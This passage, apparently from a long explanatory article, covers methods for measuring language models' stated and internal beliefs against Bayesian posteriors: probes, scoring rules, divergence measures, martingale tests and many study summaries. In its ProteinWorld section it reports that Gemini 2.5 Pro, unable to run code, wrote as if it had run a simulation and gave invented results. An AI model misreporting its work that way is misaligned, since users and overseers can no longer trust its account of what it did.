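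### What a classifier finds in the activations

The remaining method uses the model's activations instead of its answers. A tester could run several thousand number games, record the activations just before each guess, and train a *linear probe* to predict the secret number from them. The probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations for each of the eight possible numbers and converts the sums into probabilities. Training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true number. The lowest average penalty comes from giving each number a probability equal to how often it is the secret when the activations look similar. So if the activations contain all the evidence in a form the probe can use, its output will be close to the posterior, even though the posterior wasn't in its training data. Researchers call what a probe recovers an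 *internal belief*.

Sobotka and colleagues compared internal beliefs with what the same models reported. Their three open models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 70B, played three kinds of game:

- In the repeated games, the model and an opponent each chose A or B for up to 30 rounds. The model could see the payoffs, but not the fixed probability with which its opponent chose A.
- In the poker games, three players each held one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
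- In The Chameleon, four players each gave a one-word hint about a secret word, and one of them, the chameleon, had to bluff because it didn't know the word.

The researchers tried to recover five hidden facts: the opponent's probability of choosing A, the equilibrium strategies for a table of payoffs, an opponent's card, the secret word and the identity of the chameleon. They took activations from the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. For the repeated games, they collected 4,000 plays, trained the probes on 65% of them, used 15% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 20%. To get the reported belief, they gave the model the same description of the game, followed by a question about the hidden fact.

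The probes were more accurate than the models' reports for four of the five facts. Some reports were barely better than always guessing the most common value, and the reports about equilibrium strategies were worse. The exception was the secret word. The researchers had no ordinary trained probe for it, so they measured how closely the activations lined up with the model's own internal vector for each candidate word, a cruder method that nobody had tuned for accuracy.

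A probe might do the inference itself, using a record of the game that the model keeps in its activations. To check this for Llama 3.1 70B in the repeated games, the researchers trained another linear classifier on the raw facts in the prompt, such as the payoffs and past actions. It did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium strategies, while the probe on the activations did clearly better. This is good evidence that the model had done part of the inference. But for the opponent's probability of choosing A, the raw facts were almost as good as the activations, because a classifier can estimate that probability by counting past actions.

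The probes also had an advantage over the reports that this check doesn't address. The researchers drew each opponent's probability of choosing A uniformly from 0 to 1, but the prompt did not mention this. If the opponent has played one round and chosen A, the coin formula gives 2/3 as the best estimate. A probe trained on 2,600 such games can learn to give less extreme estimates after short histories, while a model that reports the share of A's so far would give 1. Some of the gap may therefore come from a prior that the probes could learn in training but the prompt left out.

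Newer models also report their beliefs more accurately. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, and found large improvements on almost every task. They could not compare those reports with internal beliefs because the companies don't give outsiders access to the activations.

Sobotka and colleagues stress that even a large gap in accuracy would not show that a model uses the information a probe finds. In the number game, the model has read every question and answer, so its activations probably contain traces of them whether or not those traces affect its guess. The researchers argue that the model could at least use the information, because every part of the model that reads the activations begins with the same kind of linear operation as the probe. But when they shifted the activations in the direction the probe had found, the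 shift had only a weak effect on the models' actions.

A model's reports are still partly connected to its internal processing, though. In the repeated games, probes generally predicted a model's stated belief more easily than they predicted the truth. Sobotka and colleagues take this as evidence that asking a model for its belief triggers processing similar to what it uses to choose an action.

### Before or after the guess

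If the tester asks for a belief after the model has guessed 5, the model may raise its probability for 5 to match, because the guess is part of the text it is continuing. Asking before the guess may change the guess itself, since the model has just written out eight probabilities, and the tester then doesn't see how it would normally play. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the internal belief into the prompt, the models' action probabilities changed considerably, although their payoffs did not consistently improve.

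A tester can avoid both problems by copying the conversation just before the guess, then asking for the guess in one copy and the belief in the other. The two copies should describe the same task. If only the belief request says to assume an unexploitable opponent, for example, a model could sensibly play against a weak opponent in one copy and state its beliefs about a strong one in the other. The tester would then record an inconsistency caused by the prompts.

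Results from one description may not hold for another. Sobotka and colleagues renamed the actions Z and Y, moved the information about the opponent to another part of the prompt, and rewrote the repeated games as a story about a chief executive choosing business strategies. The first two changes had little effect on the accuracy of the beliefs, but the business story made the smaller models much worse at estimating the opponent's strategy, perhaps because it added irrelevant detail.

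### One conversation or several

The tester also has to decide whether to ask for all the probabilities in one conversation. Using separate conversations keeps the replies from influencing each other, but the probabilities may be inconsistent. One conversation might give 0.6 to "even" and another 0.5 to "odd", which again allows a Dutch book.

Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in forecasts by testing three rules with ten scenarios each. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. In separate conversations, Gemma 4 31B gave a 15% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 80% probability that it would not. These add up to 95%, so a bookmaker can buy both bets from the model for 0.95 and collect 1 whatever happens.

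Another rule is that an event can't be more probable than something it implies. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80% probability that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026, but a 90% probability that it would close below $140. A bookmaker can sell the model the $140 bet for 0.90 and buy the $150 bet from it for 0.80, keeping 0.10. If the price closes below $140, both bets pay 1 and cancel out. If its lowest close is between $140 and $150, only the $150 bet pays, and the model owes the bookmaker 1. If it never closes below $150, neither bet pays. The model loses at least 0.10 in every case.

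The remaining rule is that two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Gemini gave a 3% probability to a conflict between India and Pakistan causing at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, but 10% to the death toll reaching "four figures".

The models broke these rules far more often in separate conversations than in a shared one. Filbry and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can apply the rules but lack a common record of their answers. The high rate in separate conversations probably exaggerates the problem, because any difference counted as a failure, even answers of 50% and 55% that should have added up to 100%, and because the researchers set the temperature to 0.7, so a model could give two different numbers for an identical question. Some of the paired descriptions were also not quite equivalent. Qwen2.5 32B gave 70% to courts "blocking" restrictions on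 postal ballots and 60% to courts "striking down" the restrictions, which is reasonable because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

The lower rate in shared conversations does not necessarily mean the model's estimates are better. When its earlier answer of 15% is in the conversation, the model only has to subtract that from 100% to be coherent, even if 15% was a bad estimate.

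Asking for everything in one reply can make beliefs fit the evidence less well. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) showed models a few points on a hidden curve and asked for its height at other positions, either in separate calls or all in one reply. In one experiment, six models saw two points, were told the type of curve, and answered without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers collected 50 completions for each version of the prompt. When the models gave all the heights in one reply, the curves were more coherent, but the heights were less often compatible with both the known points and the stated type of curve. This is probably because a model predicts each height from text that includes the heights it has already written, so an early mistake affects the rest.

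The same could happen in the number game. If the model first gives the number 1 a probability of 0.3, only 0.7 is left for the other seven numbers, and the most likely ones may end up with too little. The tester can check for this by asking for the probabilities in a different order.

### Wording that should make no difference

Lei and Cooper also varied the prompt's wording while keeping the points the same. The models' predictions improved when the prompt named the correct type of curve and got worse when it named the wrong one. The description is itself evidence, and a reasoner who trusts the prompt should use it, so this result does not show a fault in the models.

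A more revealing change was to warn the models that many curves of the stated type could still fit so few points. An ideal reasoner would already know this, so the warning would not change its belief. When the models predicted one height per call, the warning made their predictions vary more, especially where the known points left the curve most uncertain. A warning about describing food had little effect, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. When the models gave all the heights in one reply, the warning about curves had much less effect.

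Adding a one-sentence warning to the prompt made the models noticeably better at recognising which positions were uncertain. Without it, their uncertainty was often only weakly related to how much the points left open, and sometimes it was higher where less was open. A tester who used only the plain prompt would have wrongly concluded that the models could not recognise uncertain positions.

In the number game, the tester can write several versions of the request that an ideal reasoner would answer identically, and report how much the model's stated belief varies between them. If a model's probability for 5 ranges from 0.2 to 0.4 across the versions, a difference of 0.05 between two models on one version is weak evidence that their beliefs differ.

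### Telling the model how its numbers will count

The prompt can also state how the tester will score the reply. Suppose the model has been given only the first "yes", so the probability that the number is above 4 is 0.8. If the score is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, an honest report of 0.8 earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. A report of 1 earns 0.8 on average, so a model trying to maximise its score should claim to be certain.

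A *proper scoring rule* is one under which an honest report has the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the report and what happened, counting "above 4" as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better:

| Reported probability | Penalty if the number is above 4 | Penalty if it isn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
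| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The same holds for any belief. If the model believes the probability is p and reports r, its expected penalty is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on r, and the first is zero only when r = p. The logarithmic penalty used to train the probes is also proper, but it is much harsher on false certainty, and is infinite when the model gives the truth a probability of zero.

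Economists use proper scoring rules to pay people for honest estimates. A language model in a test usually receives nothing for its answers, so a scoring rule in the prompt works only as part of the instructions. If the prompt says to "get as many right as possible", the model may round 0.8 up to 1, while the Brier rule makes clear that it should report 0.8. The model may also ignore or misapply the rule, so the tester can ask for the belief in the same positions with and without it. If the answers are closer to the posterior with the rule, the plain request was underestimating how well the model can use the evidence.

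## Scoring the stated belief against the posterior

After a "yes" to "is it above 4?" and a "no" to "is it above 6?", the reference posterior in the noisy guessing game is 2/7 for each of 5 and 6 and 1/14 for each of the other six numbers. Suppose the model replies with 0.5 for 5, 0.5 for 6 and 0 for the rest. It has identified the two most likely numbers but ruled out the other six, which have a combined probability of 3/7. To score this reply, the tester needs a measure of *belief error*, the distance between the stated belief and the reference posterior.

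### Three ways to measure the error

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no overlap. Here the difference is 1/2 − 2/7 = 3/14 for each of 5 and 6, and 1/14 for each of the other six values. The distance is therefore (2 × 3/14 + 6 × 1/14)/2 = 3/7, or about 0.43, so the model would have to move 43% of its probability to match the posterior. The distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the posterior assign to any event. In this case the event is "5 or 6", which has probability 1 under the model's belief and 4/7 under the posterior. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of an action's expected payoff can therefore be wrong by at most 3/7.

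*Kullback-Leibler divergence* compares ratios instead of differences. Writing P for the posterior and Q for the stated belief, it is

the sum over all states of P(state) × log₂(P(state) ÷ Q(state))

and its unit is the bit. The reply above has a divergence of infinity, because Q is zero for numbers that P still allows. Testers avoid this by *clipping*, which means raising every very small probability to a fixed minimum and rescaling. Filbry and colleagues used a minimum of one in a million, which gives this reply a divergence of about 6.4 bits. With a minimum of one in a thousand, the same reply scores 2.2 bits. A tester should therefore report the minimum, and check whether a handful of zeros accounts for most of an average.

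Swapping P and Q gives a different score. For this reply it is only 0.81 bits, because the swapped version gives no weight to the numbers the model ruled out. Filbry and colleagues put the posterior first because, they argue, discarding a hypothesis that may be true does more harm in science than keeping a false one for too long.

*Squared error* is the sum of the squared differences, which here is 6/49, or about 0.12. It equals the amount by which the model's expected Brier penalty exceeds the expected penalty for reporting the posterior. Kullback-Leibler divergence is the same difference under the logarithmic penalty. Total variation distance has no such interpretation, but it is the easiest of the three to understand, and no single zero can dominate it.

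### Two trivial agents to beat

An error of 0.43 means little until the tester knows what an agent would score without any inference, for example by always stating equal probabilities. The table compares that agent's answer with the reply above and with a slightly underconfident reply.

| Stated belief | Total variation distance | Divergence in bits | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 on each of 5 and 6, 1/12 on each of the others | 0.07 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
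| 1/8 on every number | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 1/2 on each of 5 and 6, 0 on the others | 0.43 | infinite (6.4 after clipping) | 0.12 |

The reply that picked out the right two numbers scores worse on all three measures than an agent that ignores the game. A guess based on that reply would still be better than the agent's, because 5 and 6 are the best responses to the posterior.

The other trivial agent repeats the prior and never updates. The two agents are the same in this game because the prior is uniform, but they differ when some states are more common than others. Suppose the computer picks 8 half the time and each of the other seven numbers with probability 1/14, and it answers yes to "is it above 4?". The posterior is 7/11 for the number 8, 1/11 for each of 5, 6 and 7, and 1/44 for each lower number. The total variation distance from this posterior is 0.51 for the agent that gives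 every number equal probability and 0.19 for the agent that repeats the prior. A model with a distance of 0.30 does better than the first agent, but it would have done better still by ignoring the answer and repeating the prior.

Published errors often look less serious when compared with these baselines. Kingston and colleagues measured errors of 0.25 to 0.29 in their card games, while an agent that states equal probabilities has an error of 0.34 to 0.35. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of chess with hidden information, compares models' stated confidence with both an exact tracker of the hidden state and a uniform baseline. It confirmed the preregistered expectation that the models' statements about their beliefs would be fluent but poorly calibrated.

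### How far each answer should move the belief

A tester cannot tell from a single error score whether a model responds too little to each answer, too much, or by an amount unrelated to the evidence. Odds make this easier to see, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two states by the ratio of their likelihoods. After the first "yes", the odds of state 5 against state 1 should go from 1:1 to 4:1. A model that moves to 2:1 *under-reacts*, and one that moves to 16:1 *over-reacts*.

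On a logarithmic scale, the correct change is 2 bits, while these two models moved by 1 bit and 4 bits. A tester can plot the model's changes against the correct ones over many turns and fit a line. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, while a lower slope indicates under-reaction and a higher one over-reaction. The correlation measures whether stronger evidence brings proportionally larger changes. A model that always moves half as far as it should has a slope of 0.5 and a perfect correlation.

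The order of the answers should make no difference, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. In the number game, 1 to 4 conflict only with the first answer, and 7 and 8 only with the second, so all six numbers should have the same probability. A model that gives more probability to 1 than to 7 may be giving more weight to the latest answer. The tester can confirm this by swapping the two answers and checking whether 7 now gets more than 1. If 1 still gets more, the model may simply favour low numbers. Filbry and colleagues cite earlier research in which models weighted evidence by its position in the prompt and followed Bayes' rule only on average over many orderings.

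### Today's belief and tomorrow's

A reasoner's current belief should equal the expected value of its next belief, so a reasoner who expects to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident today. A sequence of beliefs with this property is a *martingale*.

Suppose the model has heard one "yes" to "is it above 4?", so the probability that the number is above 4 is 0.8. It asks the same question again, and the computer makes a fresh random draw for the answer. The probability of another "yes" is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and that answer would raise the belief to 16/17, or about 0.94. The probability of a "no" is 0.32, and that answer would return the belief to 0.5. The model can know that its belief will change, but the expected next belief is 0.68 × 16/17 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as the current one.

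A model that treats every answer as two independent answers already has a belief of 0.94 after the first yes. Another yes takes it to 0.996 and a no takes it to 0.5, so its expected next belief is 0.84. Its belief therefore falls by 0.10 on average after a first yes, and it rises by the same amount after a first no. A line fitted to the change in belief against the current belief has a slope of about −0.24. For a model that treats each answer as half as strong as it is, the slope is about 0.22, because its beliefs tend to keep moving in the same direction.

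The tester can run this check without waiting for both answers to occur by chance. After the first yes, the tester copies the conversation, adds a second yes to one copy and a no to the other, asks for the belief in both, and weights the replies by 0.68 and 0.32. If the weights came from the model's own probability of a yes, the check would test only coherence, since the model could be consistent with a wrong prediction. Yamin and colleagues developed a test of this kind, based on the rule that a probability should equal the average of the probabilities one would give after learning one more fact. They note that an agent can sincerely hold beliefs that fail this test.

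Bayesian updating requires the martingale property, but an agent can satisfy the property without updating at all, for example by always answering 0.5. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues, which found that language models violated the property in controlled experiments with simple random data. If the tester averages over the model's own predictions, a violation on such data shows that the model isn't following Bayes' rule, whatever its prior.

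### Coin flips and film ratings

Older models have had their best results with coin flips. Gupta and colleagues tested models that, given enough flips, updated much as Bayes' rule requires, but Samanta and colleagues consider this agreement "highly circumstantial". Their BayesBench tests, published in mid-2026, covered seven open Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which date from 2024 and have 3 to 70 billion parameters.

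How the flips were grouped into messages made a surprising difference to the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average gap between its predicted chance of heads and the correct one was 0.26 when each flip came in a separate message, 0.15 when flips came in batches of ten, and 0.18 when all 100 came at once. The prompts included running totals of heads and tails, so the model did not have to count. Always answering 1/2 would have given an average gap of very roughly 0.18 with these coins, so the model clearly beat that baseline only with batches of five or ten flips. The format mattered less for larger models.

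In the film recommender, the researchers listed the user types and star ratings as lettered options and read the probability the model assigned to each letter. Because models may favour a particular letter, they repeated each question with every answer in every position and averaged the results. The total variation distance between the models' probabilities and the posterior over types fell from 0.61 for both 3-billion-parameter models to 0.45 for Llama 70B. But the distance from the correct distribution of ratings was 0.28 for the smallest Llama model, 0.53 for Llama 70B and 0.66 for Qwen 32B.

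Samanta and colleagues conclude that models do not reliably use what they infer about a user to predict ratings. The elicitation method may partly explain this result. Suppose the correct distribution gives four stars a probability of 0.35 and spreads the rest over the other ratings. A model that thinks it should give the single best answer will put nearly all its token probability on four stars, which is a distance of about 0.65 from the correct distribution. A weak model that spreads its probability over all five ratings will look more accurate. The larger models may therefore have been no worse at judging the user, and better at picking an answer.

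BayesBench also includes conversations for which nobody can compute a posterior. In one task, models read 100 Reddit accounts of personal conflicts, piece by piece, and estimated how likely it was that other users had judged the writer to be at fault. The models gave a lower probability of fault when a simulated writer told them the story in conversation than when they read the same facts without interacting. The researchers had added the storytelling styles themselves, independently of the verdict, so an ideal reasoner's belief should not have depended on them, as it might on a real writer's style. A comparison like this can expose a bias without an exact reference, but it can't show how large the correct update would be.

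### Updates judged by the model's own likelihoods

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether larger models update more coherently. Since the evidence was ordinary text, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to it given each of two competing categories, along with the probability it assigned to each category before and after the evidence. Their *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the actual change in the log odds of the categories and the change that Bayes' theorem implies from the model's own likelihoods.

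Across 6,460 cases and five model families, the correlation was always positive and rose with model size. For Qwen2.5, it went from 0.67 at 3 billion parameters to 0.74 at 14 billion. But the slopes were all below 1, and even the larger Qwen model updated only 0.48 times as far as its likelihoods required. These were base models, trained only to predict text, so the results may not carry over to assistants built from them. The probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning, so the calculated likelihoods may have exaggerated the strength of the evidence and made a reasonable update look too small.

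A project page by co-author Riccardo Campanella, also titled *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, reports the opposite trend, with larger models deviating more from Bayes' rule. That version measured the size of the error instead of the correlation. Suppose a small model's likelihoods imply a change of 0.2 bits and it makes none, while a large model's imply a change of 4 bits and it moves 3. The large model's error is five times as large, although it followed its evidence much more closely. Imran and colleagues suggest that an error measure penalises larger models for making more confident predictions. But correlation does not show whether all the updates are too small by the same factor, so a tester should report both the correlation and the slope.

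Sobotka and colleagues adapted the coefficient to poker by asking the opponent, also a language model, how likely it would be to take each action with each possible card. These likelihoods describe the actual opponent, so the posterior doesn't have to assume equilibrium play.

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. It measured how far each update departed from Bayes' rule, a quantity called the *information processing gap*. According to Filbry and colleagues, the study's reference combined the model's own priors and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

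This can happen when the likelihoods are wrong. Suppose the prompt leaves out the noise rate and the model assumes that the computer tells the truth 98% of the time, when the real figure is 80%. After a "yes" to "is it above 4?", Bayes' rule with the model's own likelihoods gives 0.98. A model that cautiously counts the answer at half strength on the logarithmic scale would say 0.875, which is closer to the correct 0.8:

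| Method | Stated probability of "above 4" | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with the model's likelihoods | 0.98 | 0.192 |
| Half-strength update | 0.875 | 0.166 |
| Bayes' rule with the correct likelihoods | 0.80 | 0.160 |

The half-strength update breaks Bayes' rule by the model's own standards, but it happens to correct for the model's excessive trust in the computer. If the model had trusted the computer too little, halving the update would have increased the error. Chen and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the models' picture of the world is wrong. The result gives no reason to doubt the reference in a game where the prompt states the correct likelihoods, because no method can then do better on average than Bayes' rule.

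Combining likelihoods can also give a wrong posterior even when each one is correct. If two news reports copy the same source, multiplying their likelihoods counts the evidence twice. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) makes a similar point about software that asks a model for likelihoods and applies Bayes' rule to them. The update is exact only if the likelihoods are correct and it accounts for all the earlier evidence, and neither is guaranteed.

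### Poker against two references

In poker, a tester can compute one posterior from a player's cards alone and another that also uses the opponent's bets. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, did this for 1,084 beliefs that Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, stated in two-player poker. The card-only posterior represents an agent that never updates on the opponent's actions.

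The model's beliefs were closer to the card-only posterior, by just 0.014 in *Jensen–Shannon distance*. This measure compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it stays finite even when one of them contains zeros. The model gave "trash" hands, the weakest group, a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Such hands are common, so this error is an example of *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to ignore how common something is to begin with.

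The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. Ilanyan and Jain describe this as belief inertia, in which updates stay nearly the same size however strong the evidence is. Calling it "over-reaction" would be misleading, because making every update smaller would still leave them almost unrelated to the opponent's bets.

*AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system for automated scientific research, includes a simpler case of a neglected prior. Given new evidence, a model that had strongly favoured a hypothesis lowered the hypothesis's probability to 0.51, about what the evidence alone would suggest. Bayes' rule, applied to both the prior and the evidence, gave 0.74. A single example can't show how common the fault is, but it shows why a tester should include games in which the prior strongly favours some states,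 since ignoring a uniform prior causes no error.

### Belief movement in biochemical search

Akke, Yang and colleagues (late September 2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, looked for the same kinds of error in a more realistic setting. Five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, chose batches of experiments to find the best protein, catalyst or other candidate in seven existing datasets. The correct beliefs were unknown, so the researchers checked how the models' beliefs changed. A second language model read each reasoning trace and estimated the probability that the first model gave to each option being part of the best candidate. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the experiments that the models chose, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.76.

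Their two measures were the martingale slope and *excess movement*, which compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. In the number game, movement is the squared change in the belief p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). When a correct reasoner at 0.8 asks again about "above 4", the expected movement is 0.042, and uncertainty falls by 0.042 on average. For the model that counts each answer twice, the expected movement is 0.064 and uncertainty increases by 0.027, so the excess is 0.09.

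Measurement noise can look like over-reaction on both measures. For example, suppose a reasoner's belief stays fixed at 0.8 in half of all games and at 0.2 in the others, and the tester's readings are randomly 0.1 too high or too low. After a reading of 0.9, the next will be 0.8 on average, so the belief seems to have fallen. The fitted slope is −0.1, although the belief never changed. Akke and colleagues corrected for this effect. Testers who can ask for a belief twice in copies of the same conversation can instead use one reading as the current belief and the other to calculate the change, so that the same error doesn't enter both.

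After the correction, all five models still over-reacted, whether the prompts gave real chemical names, generic labels with chemical descriptions, or no chemistry at all. The largest changes came after the first batch of results. Akke and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 study by He and colleagues, in which models that reasoned repeatedly about forecasts and academic papers drifted back towards their initial views. Noise can't explain He and colleagues' result, because it pushes the slope in the opposite direction. The results may differ because new data kept arriving in the biochemical search, while the models in the other study mostly reconsidered what they already had.

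A bad prior might account for some of the movement that Akke and colleagues call over-reaction. If a model starts out 90% sure of things that are true half the time, its confidence will fall on average as data arrive, even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The martingale property holds when the average is over the data the model expects to see, which may differ from the data it gets. Such a model's first update should be much larger than the rest. The number game removes this ambiguity because the tester states the prior and draws the secret from it.

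### An invented world of proteins

The strongest evidence that models can compute a posterior comes from *ProteinWorld*, a set of protein worlds invented by Filbry and colleagues. Each world had eight classes, eight hidden properties and six possible experiments, and the prompt gave the model every probability it needed.

In a smaller demonstration with four classes, Gemma 4 31B received a value of −1.47 for a property called the Helix-Torsion Index. That value was about 29 times as probable for the class Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and practically impossible for the other two. With equal priors, the posterior probability of Xylocorein is 0.967. Without reasoning, the model gave Xylocorein 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357, a total variation distance of 0.32 from the posterior. With reasoning, it calculated the probability of the value under each class, applied Bayes' rule and reproduced the posterior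 to three decimal places.

The full experiments followed the same pattern. The researchers ran five open models without reasoning: Qwen2.5 32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4, and Qwen3.6 35B, which came out in April 2026. All five diverged substantially from the posterior after only a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments did. The older models were hardly better than chance at finding even the most likely protein.

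Reasoning brought the three newer models close to zero divergence, however many experiments they had seen. Their remaining mistakes were arithmetic slips or answers they gave after running out of space to reason. They also spent thousands of extra tokens checking results that were already correct, which would be expensive in a long series of experiments.

Reasoning helped in Twenty Questions too, although part of the gain may come from the change in elicitation method. Without reasoning, the models' beliefs soon became inconsistent with their own likelihoods. With it, all three newer models improved greatly, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

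In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the hidden properties depended on each other in such a way that the likelihoods had no formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) recognised this and correctly chose Monte Carlo simulation. It had no way to run code, but it wrote as though it had run the simulation and reported invented results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and gave two of the four classes a probability of exactly zero. With access to Python, it wrote a correct program, drew a million samples for each class and came very close to the reference.

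| Source of the probabilities | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.26 | |
| Reasoning only | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Reasoning, told not to simulate | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning and code | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

An agent that gave every class a probability of 1/4 would have had a distance of 0.12 here, far better than either answer without code. These figures come from one case, but across all runs Gemini also did badly without code and matched the Bayesian agent with it. Gemma 4 31B, however, did not invent results. It recognised that it could not run code and went straight to approximations.

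### Training on a Bayesian model's answers

Training a model on examples can also improve its belief updates. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?* reports that Gemma 2 models, released in 2024, did poorly at recommending flights and did not improve as they received more information about the user. Qiu and colleagues (2026) then trained models to imitate a Bayesian assistant, which improved their recommendations.

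Samanta and colleagues point out that Qiu and colleagues mainly measured agreement with the assistant's choices. Such agreement doesn't show how accurate the trained model's probabilities are. If the correct probabilities for three flights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a model that states 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 recommends the same flight, even though the total variation distance between its probabilities and the correct ones is 0.4. A tester who wants to know whether such training improves beliefs should also ask for the probabilities, preferably in a different task, where the model can't succeed by repeating habits it learned from the flight task.

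### Why the results differ

Some of these researchers report that models fail at Bayesian updating and others that they do it almost perfectly. They tested different models under different conditions:

| Study | Models | Reasoning or code | Were the likelihoods in the prompt? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samanta and colleagues, film ratings | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, up to 70B | neither | only averages | large errors; user type improves with size |
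| Imran and colleagues | base models up to 14B | neither | no, the model's own | updates in the right direction but too small |
| Ilanyan and Jain | Llama 3.1 70B | no built-in reasoning mode | no, they depend on the opponent | updates almost unrelated to the evidence |
| Akke and colleagues | five leading models, including GPT-5.4 | reasoning | no | over-reaction |
| Filbry and colleagues, simple ProteinWorld | Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 | reasoning | yes | close to exact |
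| Filbry and colleagues, hard ProteinWorld | Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning, with and without code | yes | poor without code, close to exact with it |

The benefit of reasoning is well supported, because Filbry and colleagues switched it on and off in the same models on the same task. The same is true of code, although they tested it with only one model. Differences between the models probably matter too, because even without reasoning, the newer models in ProteinWorld often identified the most likely protein, and the older ones did not.

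The effect of supplying the likelihoods is harder to isolate. Akke and colleagues tested recent reasoning models, which over-reacted to evidence when they had to judge its strength themselves. This fits the idea that current models calculate well and judge evidence less well, but the biochemical task also had a far larger space of possibilities and a less direct measure of belief. A cleaner test would run the number game twice with the same reasoning model, once with the noise rate in the prompt and once with only past questions, answers and secret numbers from which to estimate it. The reference posterior for the second version would have to include the uncertainty about the noise rate.

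As of early October 2026, no published results appear to compare the stated probabilities of models released since the middle of the year with an exact posterior. The failures of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are therefore poor evidence about the newest models. Given the results for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, it is reasonable to expect near-exact answers from newer models when a problem has a short formula and known likelihoods. Testers will therefore learn more from games in which the model has to estimate the likelihoods or decide for itself to run a simulation.

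## Checking whether the action follows from the belief

Suppose the model receives a "yes" to "is it above 4?" and a "no" to "is it above 6?", then has to name one number and earns a point if it is right. It states the exact posterior, 2/7 for each of 5 and 6 and 1/14 for each other number, but guesses 7. That guess has a 1/14 chance of being right, compared with 4/14 for 5 or 6, so the model loses 3/14 of a point on average. Another model states 0.5 for each of 5 and 6, and guesses 5. Its stated belief is a total variation distance of 3/7 from the exact posterior, but no other guess has a better chance of being right. A test that compared only stated beliefs would therefore rank the first model higher, even though its guess is worse.

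### The score and its chance level

The tester takes the belief from one copy of the conversation and the action from another. A program works out which legal actions are best responses to the stated belief and checks whether the model chose one of them. The model's score is the share of decisions that pass this check.

A random player also passes some of the time, so the tester subtracts the chance level from the model's score. The chance level at each decision is the number of best responses divided by the number of legal actions. For a model that states the posterior, it is 2/8, because 5 and 6 are equally good. If a model states 1/8 for every number, the chance level is 8/8, so every action passes and a pass is no evidence of consistency. The tester averages the chance levels over the same decisions used for the model's score. If a model passes 55% of the time and the average chance level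 is 40%, its margin is 15 percentage points, a quarter of the 60 points between random play and full consistency.

A model can fail this check because of rounding when two actions are nearly tied. If rounding leads it to write 0.286 for 5 and 0.285 for 6, a guess of 6 fails, even though the expected payoff under the model's stated belief is only a thousandth of a point lower. The tester can count actions as tied when their expected payoffs differ by less than a small threshold, and should also report the average payoff that the model gives up under its own belief.

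Kuhn poker shows how much a near-tie between actions can affect this check. Suppose each player has put one chip in the pot, the model holds the queen, and the opponent bets one more chip. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two if the opponent has the jack and loses two if the opponent has the king, so the two actions are equally good when the probability of the jack is 1/4. This is the posterior at equilibrium, where the player sometimes calls and sometimes folds. But if the model states a probability of 0.24 for the jack, folding becomes the only best response, and every call counts as inconsistent even though calling lowers the expected payoff by only 0.04 of a chip.

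### Five games and three small models

Kingston and colleagues used this kind of score on Qwen2.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Mistral Nemo 12B. The models played Kuhn poker, a larger poker game called Leduc, the bidding game Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, and Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's pieces. The models made about 1.2 million decisions, with no memory of earlier hands. An action in these games often leads to further moves, so the researchers calculated its value by assuming that play then followed the equilibrium strategy.

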